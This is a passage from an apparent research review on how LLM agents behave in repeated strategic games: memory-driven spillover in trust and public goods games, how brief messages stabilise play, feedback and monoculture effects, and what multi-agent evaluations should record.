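| Llama 3.3 70B | 52 | 32 | 100 | 100 |

In the trust game, four of the five models cooperated less when their partner had a long memory. This could be a spillover effect from the partner's memory, but it could also reflect the player's role. The player with the short memory was always the first player, who had the 20-point temptation, while the baseline averages both players. Comparing only first players, or swapping the memories, would remove the difference in roles.

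The partner with the long memory cooperated even less, in 4 to 31 per cent of rounds. Liu and colleagues call such players "grudge-holders". But their partners cooperated in at most 41 per cent of rounds, and cooperating becomes the better response in a single round only at 50 per cent. The grudge-holders' caution was therefore reasonable, unless cooperating would have led their partners to cooperate more.

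The evidence for spillover is weaker in the public goods game, which gives all players the same payoffs. Only GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral clearly cooperated less when the other two players had long memories, and Llama 4 Scout may have cooperated more. The researchers write of "social contagion" because average cooperation in GPT-OSS-20B's group fell from 47 to 16 per cent. But that average includes the two players with long memories, who cooperated only 5 per cent of the time. Only the remaining player's fall, from 47 to 38 per cent, could be contagion.

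### What one-sentence messages change

In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) studied non-binding messages that don't directly affect payoffs. They used four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and paired each model with a copy of itself for ten rounds. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt, snowdrift (where the best reply to a defector is to cooperate) and harmony (where cooperating always gives the higher payoff). The researchers described each game in six ways, including as a business, social or international interaction. In half of the 19,200 pairs, each player sent one sentence before each round.

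The researchers measured switching, the share of rounds in which a player changed its choice from the round before. Messages cut switching from 63.8 to 18.9 per cent on average. Of the 96 combinations of model, game and description, 71 became significantly more stable and 5 became less stable, all 5 in social or team settings. Players with messages also cooperated more and earned more.

Two models account for most of the average drop in switching. Without messages, Qwen 2.5 7B switched 94 per cent of the time and Granite 3.3 8B 92 per cent, whereas a player choosing at random with fixed odds would switch at most half the time. Both players in a pair usually switched in the same rounds, even in the game Harmony, where a player has no reason to defect. Messages largely removed this habit. Gemma 2 9B and Falcon 3 7B switched less to begin with, and messages lowered their switching by only 14.5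 and 8.3 percentage points.

Some of the effect may not depend on the messages' content. Lorè and colleagues replaced the latest message in recorded games and recalculated the probability of each choice. For Qwen, the partner's real message lowered expected switching by 12.9 points compared with no message, but irrelevant text lowered it by 7.4. For Falcon, irrelevant text worked as well as the real message.

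The effect of a message also depended on the partner's last move. After the partner had cooperated, a selfish message made Gemma's expected switching 12 points higher than a message about mutual benefit did. After the partner had defected, the selfish message made it 24 points lower. Gemma thus seems to have switched less when the message matched the partner's last move than when it contradicted it. Researchers may therefore need to study the state of the game and the messages together as well as separately.

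Stable play isn't necessarily cautious. The study also can't show how much one player's words changed the other's play, because either both players spoke or neither did. A simple test would be to let only one of them speak. In a longer game, steadier play could slow the spread of a disturbance or make an early one last longer.

### When a small disturbance grows

A change can grow when the players' actions are strategic complements, meaning that each player does more when it expects the others to do more. Suppose every player raises its activity by a fraction b of the rise it expects in the others' average. A change that first adds 1 unit to everyone's activity then adds 1 + b + b² + … = 1/(1 − b) units in total, which is 2 units if b is 0.5 and 5 units if b is 0.8. With strategic substitutes, b is negative and the change shrinks. If b is −0.5, the total is two-thirds of a unit.

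*When Machines Meet Each Other* (2025) examines such feedback in games with network effects, where the value of taking part depends on how many others do. Stronger network effects magnified the deviations from equilibrium caused by prices and by differences between the agents, but did not change the models' expectations on their own. The models came closer to equilibrium when past participation had moved steadily in one direction, but not when it had fluctuated. *How AI Agents Follow the Herd of AI?* (2025), which studies a repeated game of this kind, stresses that software can filter or reorder a model's history. An experimenter could therefore reorder the same events and see whether the players' forecasts change.

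Copies of one model might add to the problem by all reacting the same way. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared people and language models in coordination games. The models chose similar actions even without a reason to, and they adjusted how similar their choices were when the incentives changed. They were extremely good at coordinating on one action, but worse than people at continuing to choose different actions when that brought higher rewards.

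Suppose each of six neighbours has an even chance of arming in response to a change in Han. If they decide independently, all six make the same choice about 3 per cent of the time. If they always decide alike, either all six arm or none does. An average of three arm in both cases, but the number varies much more from one campaign to the next when they decide alike.

Similarity between players can also stop a disturbance. For example, two copies of the same model may send equally supported armies to the same empty territory and block each other. Chan's seven players had different personas and positions, so it is unclear how alike they were in practice. Replacing some of the copies with other models would show whether the swings become smaller.

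### What an evaluation must record

An experimenter looking for spillover effects has to record the winner and every player's results, including territory over time. The record should show which rivals gain the centres that the changed agent loses, and whether centres also move between rivals. But testing seven players separately risks false alarms. If the tests were independent, at least one would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance about 30 per cent of the time, so the experimenter should choose one overall measure in advance.

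Reports of results need to include the orders, messages and memories that each player saw. In Chan's games, the players other than Han wrote longer explanations when Han had the scrambled text, averaging 197 characters per order compared with 146 in the control games, but their mix of orders did not change detectably. The difference in length may be chance, since each prompt had only one campaign, but a record of orders alone would not have shown it.

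Each condition also needs several independent campaigns, because results varied a great deal between runs even in the much simpler games in *The Memory Curse*. The paper reports GPT-OSS-20B's average cooperation in the public goods game twice for the same setting, with all three players seeing 80 rounds. One average is 5 per cent and the other is 21 per cent, with a standard deviation of 22 points.

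Finally, the changed agent should be tested against more than one model, because models can respond differently to the same conditions. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated less when the other players had long memories, while Llama 4 Scout, if anything, cooperated more. The agent should play against copies of its own model, copies of another model, and a mix of models, with separate results for each.
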